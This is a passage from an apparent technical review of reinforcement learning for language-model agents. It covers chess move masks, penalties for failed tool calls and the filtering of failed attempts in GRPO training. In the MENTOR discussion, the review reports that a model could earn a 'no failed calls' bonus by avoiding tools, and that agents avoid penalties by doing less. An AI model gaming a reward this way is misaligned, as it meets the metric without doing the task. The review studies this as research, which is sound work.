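*VAM* trains Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to choose chess moves, and puts the mask in the prompt. Each prompt gives the position, all legal moves and a list of allowed moves, which may leave out some legal ones. The model reasons in writing and then states one move. If the move is unreadable or not on the allowed list, the model receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. Otherwise, its reward is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish.

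The training method, here and in most of the studies below, is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a relative of PPO. It samples several answers to the same prompt, eight in this case. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers contain the same move, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

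*VAM* therefore shortens the list of allowed moves to force variety. If none of the eight answers contains Stockfish's best move, the program removes the valid moves the model chose from the list and prompts it again, for up to four rounds. With 30 legal moves and eight different answers per round, six moves are left in the fourth round. A random pick then has a one in six chance of being the best move, up from one in 30. The model trains on the answers from every round.

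A move that earned a reward in the first round can earn the penalty in the second, even though the rules of chess still allow it. The penalty therefore teaches the model to obey the list in the prompt, a different skill from recognising legal moves. Unlike constrained decoding, it also leaves the model able to write any move. A model that has learned to obey the list might adapt to a feasible-set shift as soon as someone edits the list, without learning why the set changed.

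The researchers compared this with ordinary GRPO, which used the same kind of reward and penalty but never shortened the list of legal moves. They also fine-tuned models on their own correct answers. To collect these, they sampled eight answers for each of 100,000 positions. Of these samples, 5.7% of the smaller model's and 8.9% of the larger model's matched the solution.

On 10,000 new puzzles, *VAM* found the solution more often than either alternative at both model sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with *VAM* did better than the 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO. *VAM* also made better moves in full games against Stockfish at its lowest skill setting. Both GRPO versions saw the legal moves and faced a penalty, so these results show the benefit of shortening the list, not of masking over penalising. The paper does not report how often the trained models chose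 moves outside the list.

### When failed tool calls lower the reward

Agents that solve mathematics problems often write Python code, run it and read the result. For these agents, code that does not run is the equivalent of an infeasible action.

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) rewarded a model with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With no penalty for failed code, the share of answers that contained code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, and more of the code ran without errors. Deducting 0.5 for failed code did not improve accuracy. Li, Zou and Liu suspect that the penalty encouraged overly simple code, but they did not test this.

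In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition peaked at 43.1% with a penalty weight of 0.1, compared with 37.9% without the penalty. A weight of 0.5 reduced accuracy. *CodeDance* (2025) deducts 0.5 for each failed turn instead of penalising the whole answer, and reports that this helps keep the model's behaviour from becoming too uniform.

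GRPO's rescaling can make large penalties harmful. Suppose four of eight answers earn 0.6 and four earn 0.4. The advantages of the better and worse answers then differ by 2. If one of the worse answers fails and earns −1 instead, the difference in advantage between the remaining 0.6 and 0.4 answers shrinks to 0.39. If it earns −10, the difference shrinks to 0.06, so the model learns almost nothing about which valid answers were better.

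A reward for avoiding errors can also discourage tool use. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, trained small models to use tools with guidance from a larger "teacher" model. They compared several rewards, including a bonus for answers in which every tool call worked:

| What the reward covers | Mathematics | Questions that need retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 25.9 | 18.2 |
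| Correct answer, no failed calls | 26.7 | 8.6 |
| Correct answer, teacher's sequence of calls | 26.4 | 15.6 |
| Correct answer, teacher's sequence, no failed calls | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| Correct answer, teacher's set of tools, no failed calls | 28.0 | 21.1 |

The bonus brought failed calls close to zero wherever it was used, but it more than halved the retrieval score when nothing else in the reward encouraged tool use. Under the paper's formula, an answer with no tool calls also earns the bonus, since none of its calls failed. Agents without guidance from the teacher drifted towards avoiding tools even without the bonus, so the bonus cannot be the only cause.

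*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes how a model can learn to avoid tools even without a penalty. If answers that use a tool succeed less often at first, GRPO makes tool calls less likely before the model has learned to use them well. To counter this, the paper generates extra answers from a point where the model has already begun a call. Avoidance does not always occur, however. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) started from a model fine-tuned on examples of tool use, and reinforcement learning raised the number of working calls per attempt from below one to about one. Accuracy improved too.

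Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, rewarded the share of tool calls that worked and gave zero to attempts with no calls, so avoiding tools brought no bonus. They tried adding this share to the ordinary reward, and also calculating separate GRPO advantages for success and validity before combining them. The table shows the success rate, followed by the share of runs with at least one failed action:

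| Task and model size | Success reward only | Validity added to reward | Separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with code, 4B | 50.4% (41%) | 52.5% (39%) | 54.7% (35%) |
| Mathematics with code, 8B | 55.1% (38%) | 56.2% (31%) | 58.4% (29%) |
| Reading charts, 4B | 44.3% (7%) | 46.5% (6%) | 49.3% (4%) |
| Reading charts, 8B | 49.2% (13%) | 49.5% (3%) | 52.9% (2%) |
| Household tasks in text, 4B | 17.8% (84%) | 20.9% (67%) | 24.3% (64%) |
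| Household tasks in text, 8B | 31.2% (18%) | 33.6% (18%) | 41.2% (16%) |

Computing separate advantages for task success and for the share of tool calls that work keeps one signal from dominating the other. It also helps when every attempt at a task fails, because the share of working calls can still differ between attempts even though the success reward is the same.

### Failures that stay in the text

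When a server rejects a job, our dispatcher faces the same state again. A language-model agent's state usually changes after a failed action, because the action and the error message become part of the next prompt.

Wang and colleagues inserted failed actions into the history of an 8-billion-parameter model doing household tasks in a text simulation. They left the simulated house and the number of remaining actions unchanged, so the results exclude the harm from wasting a step. One failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 2.3 points for one insertion and 5.6 to 5.9 for three. With three insertions, most of the harm came from the extra text, but the failures themselves added to it.

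A record of a failed move can even make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested eight small models on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. After an illegal move and its refusal appeared in the transcript, the probability of each token in the move rose about fourfold on average. The effect was clear in four models, and one showed the opposite. The increase came mainly from having the move's text in the prompt, regardless of the referee's message. Moves that a model had been likely to play became less likely after the refusal, but the models still repeated 38% of them when they always chose the most probable token.

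Blocking the exact failed move during decoding stopped the repetition but not other illegal moves. An exact mask would keep all illegal moves out of the transcript, though agents that see only the current state wouldn't gain this benefit. Gumaan did not train the models on these games, so a penalty during training might also weaken the effect.

### Leaving failed attempts out of training

Designers can also discard failed attempts instead of penalising them. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems over several turns of reasoning and code. They called a turn "void" if it contained neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, and excluded every attempt with a void turn from the training update.

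This model scored 50.5% on the 2024 competition problems, compared with 20.8% for ordinary training. Stopping an attempt at the first void turn but still training on it gave only 26.1%. Xue and colleagues offer two explanations. Void turns tend to come with very improbable tokens, which can cause huge updates. All the tokens in an attempt also share one advantage, so a failure near the end makes the model less likely to repeat the good reasoning before it.

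The filter removes text that contains no action but keeps attempts in which complete code produces an error, so the model can still learn to correct its mistakes. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) builds extra training from such errors. A simulator writes diagnostic feedback, and the model makes several new attempts from that point. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) generates twice as many attempts as it needs and selects which ones to train on. Tool errors within its successful attempts fell, and its reasoning scores rose.

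### Which earlier results apply to text

The experiments with code penalties directly support the earlier finding that a small penalty can help where a larger one does harm. There is also some direct evidence that agents avoid penalties by doing less, although the decline in tool use in *MENTOR* also had other causes.

So far, the claim that masks speed up learning applies to language models only by analogy. Tuccio and colleagues compared their trained models with untrained ones, *VAM* varied the list under a penalty, and Lucca did no training. A direct test would be to train the same model once with constrained decoding and once with a penalty. The benefit of constrained decoding would probably be large for models like Lucca's, whose free-text moves were almost all invalid, and small for a model that rarely makes an invalid move.

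These studies also don't show whether models come to depend on constrained decoding, as the Craftax agents depended on their mask. Researchers could test this by switching off the grammar for Tuccio and colleagues' trained models and counting the invalid outputs. GRPO's suppression of tool calls is only analogous to the suppression of rarely feasible actions, because the tool calls were feasible all along and the model was not yet good at using them.
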